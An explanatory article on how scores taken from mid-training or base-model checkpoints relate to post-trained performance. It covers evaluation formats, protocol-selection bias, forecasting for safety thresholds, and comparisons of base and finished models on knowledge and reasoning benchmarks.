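# The gap between base-model and post-trained performance, and whether it can correct capability scores taken during a training run

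## What a checkpoint score measures and what a correction would have to do

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Developers train one in stages over months, and along the way they save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A mid-training checkpoint usually scores lower on tests than the finished model will, sometimes by a few points and sometimes by most of the scale. The post-training gap is the difference between a checkpoint's score and the score that the same weights reach after a specified course of further training, in a specified test set-up. If the gap followed a rule, a developer could test a partly trained model and work out what the finished one will be able to do. Such a rule would be most useful for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, because a developer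 who assumes the finished model will score as low as the checkpoint may continue without the precautions that the finished model needs.

### From pre-training to use

In pre-training, the first stage, a model reads an enormous body of text and learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of one) from the tokens before it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The result is a base model, which continues text. *No Second Run* (2026), from SII and Xinxu AI, describes a fairly small example, a model with 30 billion parameters that read 11.8 trillion tokens in three months. For most of that time it saw passages of 4,096 tokens. Over roughly the last 300 billion tokens, the team lengthened the passages to 32,768 tokens and then to 262,144. This long-context stage used transcripts of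 AI agents working on software.

The late part of pre-training is now called mid-training. Developers select its data more carefully and usually lower the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights). Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026), in *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, instead treat mid-training as a separate stage after pre-training and hold the learning rate constant after warm-up. Their longest run trained a model from NVIDIA's Nemotron family on 500 billion tokens. About 60% of these were whole code repositories and code changes with the surrounding discussion, 20% were repeated pre-training text, and 10% were agent transcripts.

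Checkpoint scores are harder to interpret because a recent base model may already have been trained on material that older models saw only in post-training. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine checkpoints across five stages of a single run. The training data first included instruction data in stage two and agent transcripts in stage three, so early and late checkpoints differed considerably in how much they still had to learn.

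Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with good responses. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) describes SFT as the same next-word training, continued on a smaller body of curated dialogues. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own outputs and training rewards the better ones. These can be the outputs people prefer or the ones that pass an automatic check of correctness, such as a program's test suite.

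Scaffolds and inference-time compute also raise scores after the weights have stopped changing. A scaffold is the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act, so it can run a command, read the result and try again. Inference-time compute is the computation used while the model answers, which increases with longer reasoning, more steps or more attempts.

A base model has had none of this training. As *Who Put the I in AI?* points out, it may well follow a question with another question, because questions in its training text often come in series. In a trial run, SII and Xinxu AI saw a model respond to a tester's request for a dinner recommendation by writing a multiple-choice quiz about whether a sentence made sense, then starting to solve it. The team traced this behavior to badly filtered synthetic data, so other base models may not share it. But any base model continues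 with whatever its training text has made likely. A grader checking for a restaurant recommendation would give the quiz a zero, even if the model could name many restaurants.

A checkpoint score depends on both what the model can do and how well the test brings it out. Evaluators call the effort to bring out a model's abilities elicitation, and they worry about under-elicitation, where the model has an ability that the test misses.

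### Why test before the run ends

Evaluators could avoid this problem by waiting for the finished model, but money is one reason not to. A full-length run in *No Second Run* takes hundreds of thousands of GPU-hours, and most projects can afford only one. Qin, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *APTBench*, argue that changing a model's core abilities after pre-training is prohibitively expensive and often disappoints, so developers want to measure those abilities while they can still change the data. Developers must also choose which checkpoint to post-train. Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026), in *Before They Can Solve*, say this choice commits developers to heavy spending before anyone can see the abilities that the spending is meant to produce.

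The other reason is that a model can do harm before its release. In August 2026, after a security incident involving the model-hosting company Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow with their capability. It was then delaying its largest planned RL run while it did smaller training runs and evaluations. It wanted evidence mainly about the model's behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards, and only partly about capability. But it had to decide whether to start a stage of training using evidence gathered before that stage, and a correction would address the same problem.

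Safety policies also provide for evaluations during training. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, lists the typical times for evaluations as before deployment, during training and after deployment. Companies that sign the European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) accept that model evaluations are integral "along the entire model lifecycle".

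### The formula and the parts of the gap

Let *s* be the checkpoint's score under a stated protocol, meaning the exact prompt, examples, answer format and scoring rule. Let *z* stand for other facts about the checkpoint, such as its size, how many tokens it has read and whether agent transcripts were among them. Let *R* be the recipe: all later training, plus the scaffold and the compute allowed in the final test. The score *S* of the finished system is then

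*S* = *f*(*s*, *z*, *R*) + *error*

and the gap is *S* − *s*. A correction is a particular choice of *f*.

The gap breaks into steps. Write *s*₀ for the raw score, *s*₁ for the score of the same weights under the best protocol anyone has found, *s*₂ for the score after SFT, *s*₃ after RL, and *s*₄ with the full scaffold and inference-time compute. Then

gap = (*s*₁ − *s*₀) + (*s*₂ − *s*₁) + (*s*₃ − *s*₂) + (*s*₄ − *s*₃)

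The sum holds by construction, but the size of each term depends on the order in which an evaluator adds them. SFT looks more powerful if nobody has first tried a better prompt, because its measured gain then includes what the prompt would have recovered. On agentic tasks, where a model must act over many steps, the score is often negligible until the model has a scaffold.

Results for one base model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, give a rough idea of the terms. The test is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real bugs from public code repositories well enough to pass each project's tests. According to Yu and colleagues, base models in an ordinary scaffold typically solve nothing even over many attempts, because they cannot issue well-formed tool commands. Qin, Huang and colleagues changed the scaffold without changing the weights. They formatted the session as structured text for the model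 to continue, supplied a few opening steps from another model's session, and allowed one hint for each of two ways of getting stuck. The base model then solved 39.2% of the tasks. Yu and colleagues gave the same base model 1,000 steps of SFT and measured 61.2%. Qwen's own post-trained release has a public score of 69.2%.

On a naive reading, 39 points came without any change to the weights, 22 from a short course of SFT, and 8 from the rest of the developers' recipe. These differences are accurate only to within several points, because the three figures come from different test set-ups and the opening steps gave the base model some help in finding its way around the repository. Still, a raw score near zero was compatible with a lot of ability.

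The example also has two finished scores for one set of weights, and neither is the true one, because the gap depends on the post-training recipe. Singhal and colleagues gave the same SFT to a Nemotron base model and to a version of it with 100 billion tokens of mid-training. After 33 billion tokens of SFT, the two scored nearly the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 57.1% and 57.9%. After 100 billion tokens, they scored 59.7% and 63.5%. The longer recipe added 2.6 points to one checkpoint and 5.6 to the other, so the effect of a better recipe also depends on the weights it starts from.

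Post-training recipes also improve after the gap is measured. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* describes OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose developers raised its average score on their post-training tests from 35 to 48 between versions while leaving most of pre-training unchanged. The essay counts the end of pre-training as part of post-training, so the two versions may not have started from exactly the same weights. Anyone who measured the gap with the first recipe would have underestimated it by 13 points.

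For a safety test, somebody therefore has to decide which recipes count. The European code gives a partial answer. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), signatories must use elicitation that is at least state-of-the-art and matches both the model's expected use and what potential misusers could manage. The listed examples include fine-tuning, scaffolding, tools and test-time compute.

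How much we can learn from a checkpoint also depends on whether post-training reveals existing abilities or creates new ones, which is still disputed. Interconnects argues that post-training extracts and amplifies behaviour already latent in the base model, citing as evidence that RL on a few thousand prompts can beat SFT on millions of worked mathematics examples. Yu and colleagues lean the same way, citing earlier findings that RL mainly sharpens solutions the base model could already sample. Opponents take those very large fine-tuning sets, one of which kept improving a model's mathematics up to 14.3 million examples, as a sign that models learn new skills late. Interconnects concedes that post-training can teach new skills and that the hard part is knowing when a skill is new. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, allows for both views, holding that some training expands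 the range of behaviour a model can reach and some reshapes behaviour within that range. A thorough enough examination of the checkpoint could in principle find the model's ceiling if post-training only reveals abilities, but examining the checkpoint alone won't be enough if post-training creates them, because the ceiling then also depends on the recipe.

### Levels, rankings and bounds

The simplest *f* adds the same number of points, a gap measured once, to every later checkpoint's score. Neither this rule nor any other that uses *s* alone and rises with it can change the order of two checkpoints. But the order did change when SII and Xinxu AI compared 23 checkpoints of their run before and after a small amount of SFT. Among 13 checkpoints from the first phase, the one with the best base score came third after SFT, and the one in sixth place came first. The rank correlation (1 for identical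 orders, 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.796 in that group and only 0.438 among ten later checkpoints. The team ran each SFT once and used different benchmarks before and after, so some of the reordering is noise. Even so, a correction based only on the raw score would have a hard time distinguishing these checkpoints.

A more ambitious *f* is a function fitted to past models. The evaluator collects models with both a checkpoint score and a finished score, fits a curve, and uses it to forecast the new model's finished score, with a typical error. The forecast can be badly wrong if the checkpoint test is a poor predictor of the finished score. In the APTBench paper, six base models scored between 86 and 88 on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, but their finished versions spanned 30 points on SWE-bench Verified. A curve fitted to MMLU scores would have given all six nearly the same forecast.

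A developer choosing between checkpoints only needs to rank them correctly, and a test can do that without predicting how high their scores will be after post-training. Yu and colleagues built a test of this sort, which measures how much probability a base model gives to an edit that fixes a bug. Across ten pairs of base and post-trained models, the test's ranking of the base models had a correlation of 0.964 with the ranking of the post-trained models. For HumanEval, an older test of writing short functions, the correlation was −0.394.

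It is less clear how well such tests can rank models that perform similarly. Singhal and colleagues tried the same kind of measure on variants of their own models and found that it did not track post-training results closely enough to guide their choices. This is probably because the variants differed by a few points, whereas the ten pairs include finished models 30 points apart.

A safety decision requires accurate absolute scores. Yu and colleagues put three base models through the same SFT and got 28.5%, 53.1% and 61.2% on SWE-bench Verified. The publicly reported scores of the finished versions are 38.8%, 60.5% and 69.2%. The SFT scores put the models in the same order, which would be enough for a developer choosing a checkpoint, but each score is 7 to 10 points too low. Suppose these were scores on a test of hacking ability and the developer had promised stricter security at 65%. The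 strongest model would have been judged safe from its SFT score, but its released version would have exceeded the threshold.

A good forecast of the level does not solve this problem. If its errors fall evenly on both sides, the finished model will score above the forecast about half the time, and the two kinds of mistake have very different consequences here. The developer needs an upper bound, a number *U* that *S* has only a small, stated chance of exceeding. The safety margins that some developers add to measured scores are rough attempts at such a bound. A bound of 100% is never exceeded but is useless, so the difficulty is making *U* low enough to inform a decision while keeping the chance of exceeding it small.

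Past models can supply such a bound, but a reliable one requires many of them. Suppose an evaluator tests a forecasting rule on ten models that weren't used to fit it, finds the largest amount by which any finished model beat its forecast, and adds that amount to the next forecast. If the next model is a random draw from the same population as the ten, the chance that it exceeds the bound is at most 1 in 11. Lowering that chance to 1 in 100 takes 99 models, and Yu and colleagues had only ten pairs. The assumption that the next model comes from the same population is an even bigger weakness, because that model will be trained with a newer recipe.

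## How prompt and answer format change a base model's score

Evaluators can put the same multiple-choice question to a base model in at least three ways, and the same weights can score at chance in one format and well above chance in another. Some of what looks like a post-training gap is therefore only a difference between protocols. This difference is the term *s*₁ − *s*₀ in the sum above, and an evaluator can recover it without any further training.

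### One question in three formats

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024), a standard for testing base models, uses a school science question about the main material in Earth's core. The options are basalt, iron, magma and quartz.

| Format | What the model receives | How the evaluator scores it |
|---|---|---|
| Cloze | The question, then "Answer:" | Compares the probabilities of "basalt", "iron", "magma" and "quartz" as the next words |
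| Letter | The question, the four options labelled A to D, then "Answer:" | Compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" |
| Generated | The question, the labelled options and an instruction to end with "the answer is X" | Lets the model write, searches the text for that phrase and checks the letter |

In the cloze format the model never sees the options side by side. For an answer *a* with tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on, the evaluator computes

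ℓ(*a*) = Σⱼ log P(*a*ⱼ | question, *a*₁ … *a*ⱼ₋₁)

and counts the answer with the highest ℓ as the model's choice. Every extra token lowers ℓ, so short answers have an advantage. So do common wordings: "bathtub" tends to beat "whirlpool bath" whatever the question is. Evaluators compensate by dividing ℓ by the number of characters, or by subtracting the log-probability that the answer has when the question is missing. Gu and colleagues fixed one such rule for each of ten benchmarks. Compared with picking the best rule separately for every model, this cost them about one point at most on any benchmark.

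### Where right answers get lost

The cloze format suits an early checkpoint because it is ordinary next-word prediction. Texts about Earth's core often mention iron, so a model that has read enough of them will find "iron" likely after the question. The letter "B" has no such connection to the subject. To answer "B", the model has to identify the right option and then give its label. A model that can't yet do this chooses by its bias towards particular letters. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, mention that smaller models have a particularly strong bias towards "A". A model that always answers "A" will score about 25% on four-option questions, however much geology it has learned.

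Gu and colleagues tested checkpoints of OLMo-7B-0424, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on MMLU in both the cloze and letter formats. Early in training, the cloze score gave a useful signal while the letter score was no better than chance. The letter score began to climb at around 400 billion tokens, as the model learned to answer by letter. Late in training it was well ahead, because the cloze score had levelled off. Someone who looked only at the letter scores would have wrongly concluded that the model learned nothing from the first 400 billion tokens.

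The same pattern appears across finished base models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, the weakest 8 of 15 models scored close to random with letters but above random with cloze. The strongest, Llama3-70B, scored 93.7% with letters and 69.0% with cloze. Cloze has a lower ceiling partly because it can't handle options like "none of the above", and partly because ℓ still depends on how an answer is worded. A cloze score can show that an early checkpoint is learning, but it is of limited use for a correction because it isn't on the same scale as a finished model's letter score, and the difference between them has no clear meaning.

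Scoring can fail in more ways when the model generates its answer. The model may never write the phrase that the parser searches for, or may hit the length limit first. It may also answer correctly and then keep writing. *No Second Run* describes a pilot model that received only a heading announcing a new example and wrote near-identical division problems until it was cut off. If a model does this after answering a test question, a parser that reads the last answer in the text will grade the answer to a problem the model made up.

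*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the technical report on the Ling 2.0 models, warns that weak instruction-following during pre-training can make evaluations misleading. The Ling team kept benchmarks if their scores were stable over the run and ranked models consistently with the models' post-trained results. It rewrote the others with lighter instructions or as fill-in-the-blank questions.

*daVinci-LLM* (2026) reports that likelihood scoring and generated answers can rank base models in opposite orders, with generation favouring models that saw a lot of question-and-answer text in pre-training. The share of such text can also change during a run. In *No Second Run*, question-and-answer data made up 10% of the mixture after the first 7 trillion tokens and 32% in the first long-context stage. If a checkpoint's score on generated answers jumps after such a change, the model may have learned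 either more science or how to finish an answer.

### Trivial changes to the prompt

Even within one format, seemingly trivial details can change a model's score. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed the formatting of prompts but not their meaning, and LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 points. That is an extreme case, but the sensitivity persisted with larger models, more solved examples and instruction tuning. How well a format worked for one model also correlated only weakly with how well it worked for another, so giving every model the same prompt isn't enough to make a comparison fair.

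In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested 7 models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, on 6 benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They attribute much of the models' prompt sensitivity to likelihood scoring and to rigid matching that rejected correct answers in different words. Evaluators can grade a finished model's answers by meaning instead, but this finding is less helpful for base checkpoints, which they usually score by likelihood or rigid matching.

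The most direct evidence on checkpoints comes from *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways of scoring 26 models on 80 tasks in four languages. The models each have 2 billion parameters and differ only in their training data. For six Norwegian models, two defensible set-ups produce nearly opposite final rankings, with a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of −0.6. Since there are no ties, this means the two set-ups ordered 12 of the 15 pairs of models differently. The model trained on MADLAD-400, a web corpus, came first in one ranking and last in the other.

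The two set-ups differed in five ways, including cloze versus lettered answers and accuracy versus raw answer probability, so format alone doesn't explain the reversal. But the ranking reversed even though both set-ups took the precautions of using five solved examples and keeping the best of several prompts.

Qian and colleagues judged each set-up by whether scores rose with training, were clearly above chance and ranked models consistently from one checkpoint to the next. Using several prompts and five solved examples helped throughout. Cloze questions and scoring by answer probability worked better for small models, while answering by letter and scoring by accuracy became competitive in three larger models with at least 7 billion parameters. A set-up that meets these criteria gives a steady signal, but its scores can still be far from what the model will reach after post-training.

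OLMES standardizes many of these choices. It fixes the wording, supplies five hand-picked examples with a balanced spread of correct answers, and has the evaluator run both the cloze and letter formats and keep the better result. The choice of format can matter a lot. Three earlier sources reported scores between 54.9% and 60.0% for Mistral-7B on ARC-Challenge, while under OLMES it scored 78.6% with the letter format.

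*2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a later OLMo model, follows the standard but tests MMLU with letter answers only, to save computation, because all the models in its comparison score much higher that way. This is reasonable for finished base models, but it would have hidden all of OLMo-7B-0424's progress during the first 400 billion tokens of training.

### Giving every model the same practice

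Another approach is to stop hunting for a fair prompt and let every model practise. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, from 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted accuracy *A* with

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *c*ₑ) + θ*N* + *r*

where *C* is pre-training compute, *c*ₑ the point at which scores leave chance, *r* the chance score, and *N* is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is then the lead of newer models at equal compute. It came to about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

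They then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 worked problems for GSM8K. The newer models' leads on both benchmarks became small and statistically insignificant. Older models gained far more from the fine-tuning, often rising at least 10 percentage points from chance. The newer models had apparently already done much of this kind of training during pre-training.

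There is strong evidence that newer models led on MMLU because of the question format and not because they knew more. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues removed the lead without any fine-tuning by asking the questions in cloze form. They also produced a lead by changing the format of ARC-Challenge and of HellaSwag, a test of picking the likeliest continuation of an everyday event. Newer models had no significant advantage on either test in the usual cloze format, but they had a large one when the same questions had lettered options. Fine-tuning on the MMLU practice set removed that advantage.

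The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Three passes through 200 million tokens of worked solutions could teach a model some arithmetic reasoning as well as the layout of an answer, and there is no equivalent of the cloze check to separate the two. The 19 points therefore show what a modest amount of training can equalise, not what a better prompt would recover.

Practice also helped with floor effects, where scores are too close to chance to tell models apart. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat chance on MMLU at around 10²² arithmetic operations of pre-training. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice examples, they did so at about 6 × 10²⁰, a seventeenth as much compute. A linear fit of accuracy to the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. The closer fit is much more useful for forecasting from small or early models.

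It also means that a gap measured on older models will be too big for a newer model trained on the format during pre-training. The method also needs practice data, which Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues admit may be expensive or unavailable for many tasks. Evaluators of dangerous abilities could easily face this problem.

### Keeping the best score

*No Second Run* extends the OLMES rule from two formats to a larger collection of protocols. Its method, called max-over-protocols evaluation, scores each checkpoint under every available protocol and keeps the highest score on each benchmark. The protocols include both likelihood scoring and generation, and they differ in the number of solved examples and in how they match the final answer.

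For coding tests such as HumanEval, there are five protocols. In one, the model sees three examples and then continues a function signature and description. The other four give an instruction, with three examples or none, and either supply the signature or leave the model to write the whole function. The protocol that gave the highest score changed during the run, so whichever one the team had fixed at the start would have understated the ability of some checkpoints.

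The method has a statistical flaw, which is that the highest of several noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Suppose *k* protocols all have the same true score, and each measured score has a normal error with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the others. The expected maximum exceeds the true score by

*bias* = *m*ₖ · σ · √(1 − ρ)

where *m*ₖ is the expected largest of *k* independent standard normal draws: 0.56 for two and 1.16 for five. HumanEval has only 164 problems. At a true score of 60%, with one answer per problem, σ is about 3.8 points. Five protocols with independent errors would then add 4.4 points. Errors are probably correlated, since all the protocols use the same problems, and with ρ at 0.5 the figure falls to 3.1. On MMLU, with its 14,042 questions, even independent errors would add less than half a point.

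These are worst cases, because the bias is greatest when the protocols score equally well. If one is 25 points ahead, it wins every time and the bias nearly disappears. During a training run, the bias will grow as two protocols cross and shrink as they separate, so part of a rise or a plateau in the maximum could come from the crossing. Averaging over many benchmarks cancels ordinary errors but not this bias, which is upward on every benchmark.

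*No Second Run* does not report any adjustment for this. A simple adjustment would be to choose the best protocol on half of the questions, score the checkpoint on the other half, then swap the halves and average the two scores. Using several answers per problem would also help, and the team used four for HumanEval in its final comparison of models.

If an evaluator always used the same protocols and questions, a constant bias would do little harm. It would raise the checkpoint score and lower the measured gap by the same amount, so the two errors would cancel in a forecast. The bias becomes a problem when evaluators try more prompts or protocols on one model than on another. In the final comparison of base models, the team used default settings for six models but gave Gemma-4-26B-A4B the best of several prompts and protocols, because its weak instruction-following made it very sensitive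 to them. It still came last, averaging 55.7%, so a lucky choice of prompt or protocol can't have changed the team's conclusion about that model.

A maximum can also be too low, because it covers only the protocols that somebody tried. It is a better estimate of *s*₁ than any single score, but it is not an upper bound on what the weights can do.

### How much of the gap is format

An early checkpoint can appear ignorant on a lettered exam entirely because of the format. On mathematics, two reinforcement learning experiments suggest that format accounts for only part of the gain from training. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) describes training a model on a single problem. As a control, the researchers rewarded only the format of the answer, regardless of whether it was correct, and the score on MATH-500, a set of competition-style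 problems, rose by about 29 points. Rewarding correct answers added another 7.4. About four-fifths of the total gain therefore needed no information about which answers were correct. Averaged over the paper's benchmarks, the share was about two-thirds, with 11 points from format and another 5.8 from correctness.

*Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) found that a format-only reward matched a correctness reward for the first 15 training steps, and it attributed about 85% of the improvement in that phase to format. After that, the format-only model barely improved, even past 100 steps.

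Both experiments changed the weights, so they don't show that a better prompt would have recovered the same points. Rewarding a well-formatted final answer may also teach a model to stop rambling or to finish its working, which a prompt might not do. Four-fifths is therefore probably an optimistic estimate of how much a search over protocols could recover.

Searching for a better format closed much less of the gap for Gemma. The base model scored 36.2% on MATH-500 with the best of several protocols, and 84.8% after the light SFT that *No Second Run* gave to all its base models. Longer reasoning or an untried protocol may explain some of the remaining difference of nearly 49 points, but a developer who assumed that format explains most of the gap would have been badly wrong about this model. The evaluator has to measure *s*₁ separately for each checkpoint, because no standard allowance for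 format would fit both Gemma and the model that gained 29 points from a format reward.

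## The gap on knowledge and exam benchmarks

Base and post-trained models can score almost the same on exams. In the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of 28 exams, ranging from law-school admission to wine service, to two versions of GPT-4. One was the base model, and the other was post-trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the answers people prefer. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI took this to mean that the model's exam ability came mostly from pre-training. If that were true of every knowledge test, a developer could use a checkpoint's score to estimate the post-trained model's score with little correction. Later results partly support this for isolated facts, but not for questions that a model has to reason through.

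### What the GPT-4 comparison held constant

Both models got the same style of prompt, which showed several questions from a similar exam, each with a written explanation and an answer. These examples gave the base model a format to copy. Each model then wrote an explanation for the new question before choosing a letter. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison on essays and other free-response questions, because its method for those questions probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

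Scores on individual exams changed a lot. The RLHF model did better than the base model on 13 of the 28 exams and worse on 15. It gained 13.4 points on AP Chemistry and lost 13.3 on AP Microeconomics, but those exams have only 60 and 30 questions, so the changes amount to eight and four answers. The variation across the exams is about what chance would produce if the two models were equally able.

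The average is also imprecise. If the two models' errors are independent, the difference of 0.3 points has a standard error of about 1.5, so the data are compatible with a true gap of 3 points in either direction. Weighting each question equally, instead of each exam, puts the RLHF model about 0.2 points behind, mostly because it scored 74.7% on a 1,080-question medical exam where the base model scored 77.9%.

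Post-training did change the model's confidence. OpenAI measured the probabilities that each model gave to the letters A to D on part of MMLU. The base model was well calibrated, meaning answers it gave a 70% probability were right about 70% of the time. The RLHF model was much less well calibrated. Accuracy can stay the same when this happens, because a model whose most likely answer rises from 60% to 95% probability still picks that answer. But a correction based on answer probabilities may no longer work, since the average probability of the chosen answers is a fair estimate of accuracy for a calibrated base model but can be misleading after post-training.

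TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, gave a different result from the exams. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but OpenAI saw large improvements over GPT-3.5 after RLHF. One question is whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, and the wrong options include the proverb that you can't. A base model is likely to continue with the proverb because that is what people usually write. It can do this even if it has learned that the proverb is false, so missing knowledge probably doesn't explain all of the gap. OpenAI didn't check the RLHF data for TruthfulQA questions, which could also have raised the score.

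GPT-4's post-training came before the RL now used to train models to reason at length. The exam result therefore shows that one early recipe added little when both models could write a short explanation, but not how much a reasoning recipe would add.

### Base and post-trained scores in recent reports

Developers rarely publish a matched comparison like this one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Flash (284 billion parameters) and Pro (1.6 trillion). It reports base-model scores on 24 benchmarks but post-trained scores on only two of those. The two are SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with more options per question and more multi-step problems.

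Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) provide a second set of pairs in *Olmo 3*. They tested their own open models and several others, using one suite of tests for base models and another for post-trained models. Both suites include MMLU.

| Model | Test | Base (%) | Post-trained (%) | Mismatch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 28 exams | 73.7 | 74.0 | None known | +0.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | SimpleQA Verified | 30.1 | 23.1 without reasoning; 34.1 with maximum reasoning | Set-up, reasoning | Not computed |
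| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | SimpleQA Verified | 55.2 | 45.0 without reasoning; 57.9 with maximum reasoning | Set-up, reasoning | Not computed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | MMLU-Pro | 68.3 | 83.0 without reasoning; 86.2 with maximum reasoning | Set-up, reasoning | Not computed |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MMLU-Pro | 73.5 | 82.9 without reasoning; 87.5 with maximum reasoning | Set-up, reasoning | Not computed |
| Apertus 70B | MMLU | 69.3 | 70.2 | Test suite | Not computed |
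| OLMo 2 32B | MMLU | 75.0 | 77.1 | Test suite | Not computed |
| Olmo 3 32B | MMLU | 76.2 | 86.4 | Test suite, reasoning | Not computed |
| K2-V2 70B | MMLU | 75.6 | 88.4 | Test suite, probably reasoning, possibly weights | Not computed |

Only in the GPT-4 row are the two scores comparable enough to subtract one from the other. DeepSeek's base models were given 25 solved examples on SimpleQA Verified and five on MMLU-Pro, while the finished versions answered in chat modes with different amounts of reasoning. For K2-V2, an open model from the LLM360 project, Ettinger and colleagues used a base checkpoint that its developers uploaded in January 2026, after the release of Olmo 3, so the finished version may have been trained from slightly different weights.

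The unmatched rows are still useful for comparing models. All the base MMLU scores come from one suite and all the post-trained scores from another, so any advantage a suite gives all models equally cancels out. OLMo 2, K2-V2 and Olmo 3 were within 1.2 points of each other as base models but spread over 11.3 points after post-training. For these three models, the base MMLU score was a poor predictor of even the post-trained score on the same exam.

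The most obvious difference between the models is reasoning. Olmo 3's post-trained version writes out a long chain of thought before answering, and scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. K2-V2 scored 78.4%, which suggests it does something similar. OLMo 2 scored 4.6% and Apertus scored 0.3%. Apertus's MMLU score also barely changed.

The DeepSeek models also show that adding a fixed number of points to the base model's score won't work for MMLU-Pro, even within one family. Pro, the larger model, led Flash by 5.2 points as a base model. After post-training, Pro had no lead without reasoning and a lead of 1.3 points with maximum reasoning. On SimpleQA Verified, Pro led by 25.1 points before post-training and 23.8 points after, with maximum reasoning. Pro therefore kept most of its lead in factual knowledge but lost most of its lead on worked problems.

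This would affect a developer's forecast for the next model in the family. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that model's base score on MMLU-Pro as 74.1%, alongside unchanged scores for the two V4 base models. Assuming that post-training will add as many points as it did for V4-Flash gives a predicted finished score, without reasoning, 5.3 points higher than assuming the gain seen for V4-Pro. The mismatch between set-ups doesn't explain this difference, because it affects both forecasts equally.

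### Recall and worked problems

Post-training should change recall scores less than other knowledge scores. A question about the year of a minor treaty, for example, has no intermediate steps to reason through, so a model that never learned the date can't deduce it. Post-training is also unlikely to teach the date, because its data is usually tiny compared with pre-training data and covers few obscure facts.

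A model may know every law it needs for a graduate-level physics question and still fail, because it has to combine them in the right order. If it answers at once, it has to do all of this in the computation that produces the first token of the answer, whereas writing out its working lets it store an intermediate result in the text, read it back and correct it. This helps on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions written by experts, and on much of MMLU-Pro.

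The best test of this would give the same model both kinds of question before and after post-training. Neither *DeepSeek-V4* nor *Olmo 3* lists GPQA in its main tables of base results, so the scores from before post-training are missing. But Ettinger and colleagues ran the same post-training evaluation suite on two finished models made from the same base, Qwen 2.5 32B. One is Qwen's own instruction-tuned version, and the other is a DeepSeek model fine-tuned on reasoning transcripts from DeepSeek's larger R1 model.

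| Test | Qwen's instruct version (%) | DeepSeek's reasoning version (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, short factual questions | 28.0 | 26.7 | −1.3 |
| MMLU | 84.6 | 88.0 | +3.4 |
| GPQA | 44.6 | 61.8 | +17.2 |

The reasoning recipe added 17 points on the hardest problems and nothing on recall, as the argument predicts. The comparison covers two recipes but not the raw base model, so it shows the extra effect of reasoning, not the whole gap.

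The other models in the suite fit the same pattern. OLMo 2 and Apertus had the two lowest GPQA scores of the ten models, at 36.4% and 27.9%, but the two highest PopQA scores, at 37.2% and 33.6%. The models differ in size and training data, so this is weaker evidence, but it does show that a model can score far lower than others on worked problems without scoring lower on factual questions.

*DeepSeek-V4* complicates the argument. Each V4 model can run with no reasoning, a lot of reasoning or the maximum, all with the same weights. Going from none to the maximum raised Pro's score on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, from 72.9% to 90.1%. It also raised Pro's score on the factual questions in SimpleQA Verified from 45.0% to 57.9%, a bigger rise in points than on MMLU-Pro. Flash gained 11 points on SimpleQA Verified.

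This is partly because MMLU-Pro leaves less room for improvement. Reasoning removed 63% of Pro's errors on GPQA Diamond, 27% on MMLU-Pro and 23% on SimpleQA Verified. Still, removing nearly a quarter of the errors on pure recall is more than the simple account allows. A reasoning model can list several candidate answers and check each against other things it knows, or recall related facts first. It may also be more willing to guess. Nearly all of Pro's gain on SimpleQA Verified came between the second mode and the maximum, so ordinary reasoning hardly improved its recall.

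### When post-training lowers the score

Without reasoning, both finished V4 models scored below their own base models on SimpleQA Verified. Pro fell from 55.2% to 45.0% and Flash from 30.1% to 23.1%. Forgetting is unlikely to explain these drops, even though post-training changes the weights that hold the facts. The maximum-reasoning mode uses the same weights as the mode without reasoning and scored above the base model in both cases, so most of the missing facts must still have been in the weights.

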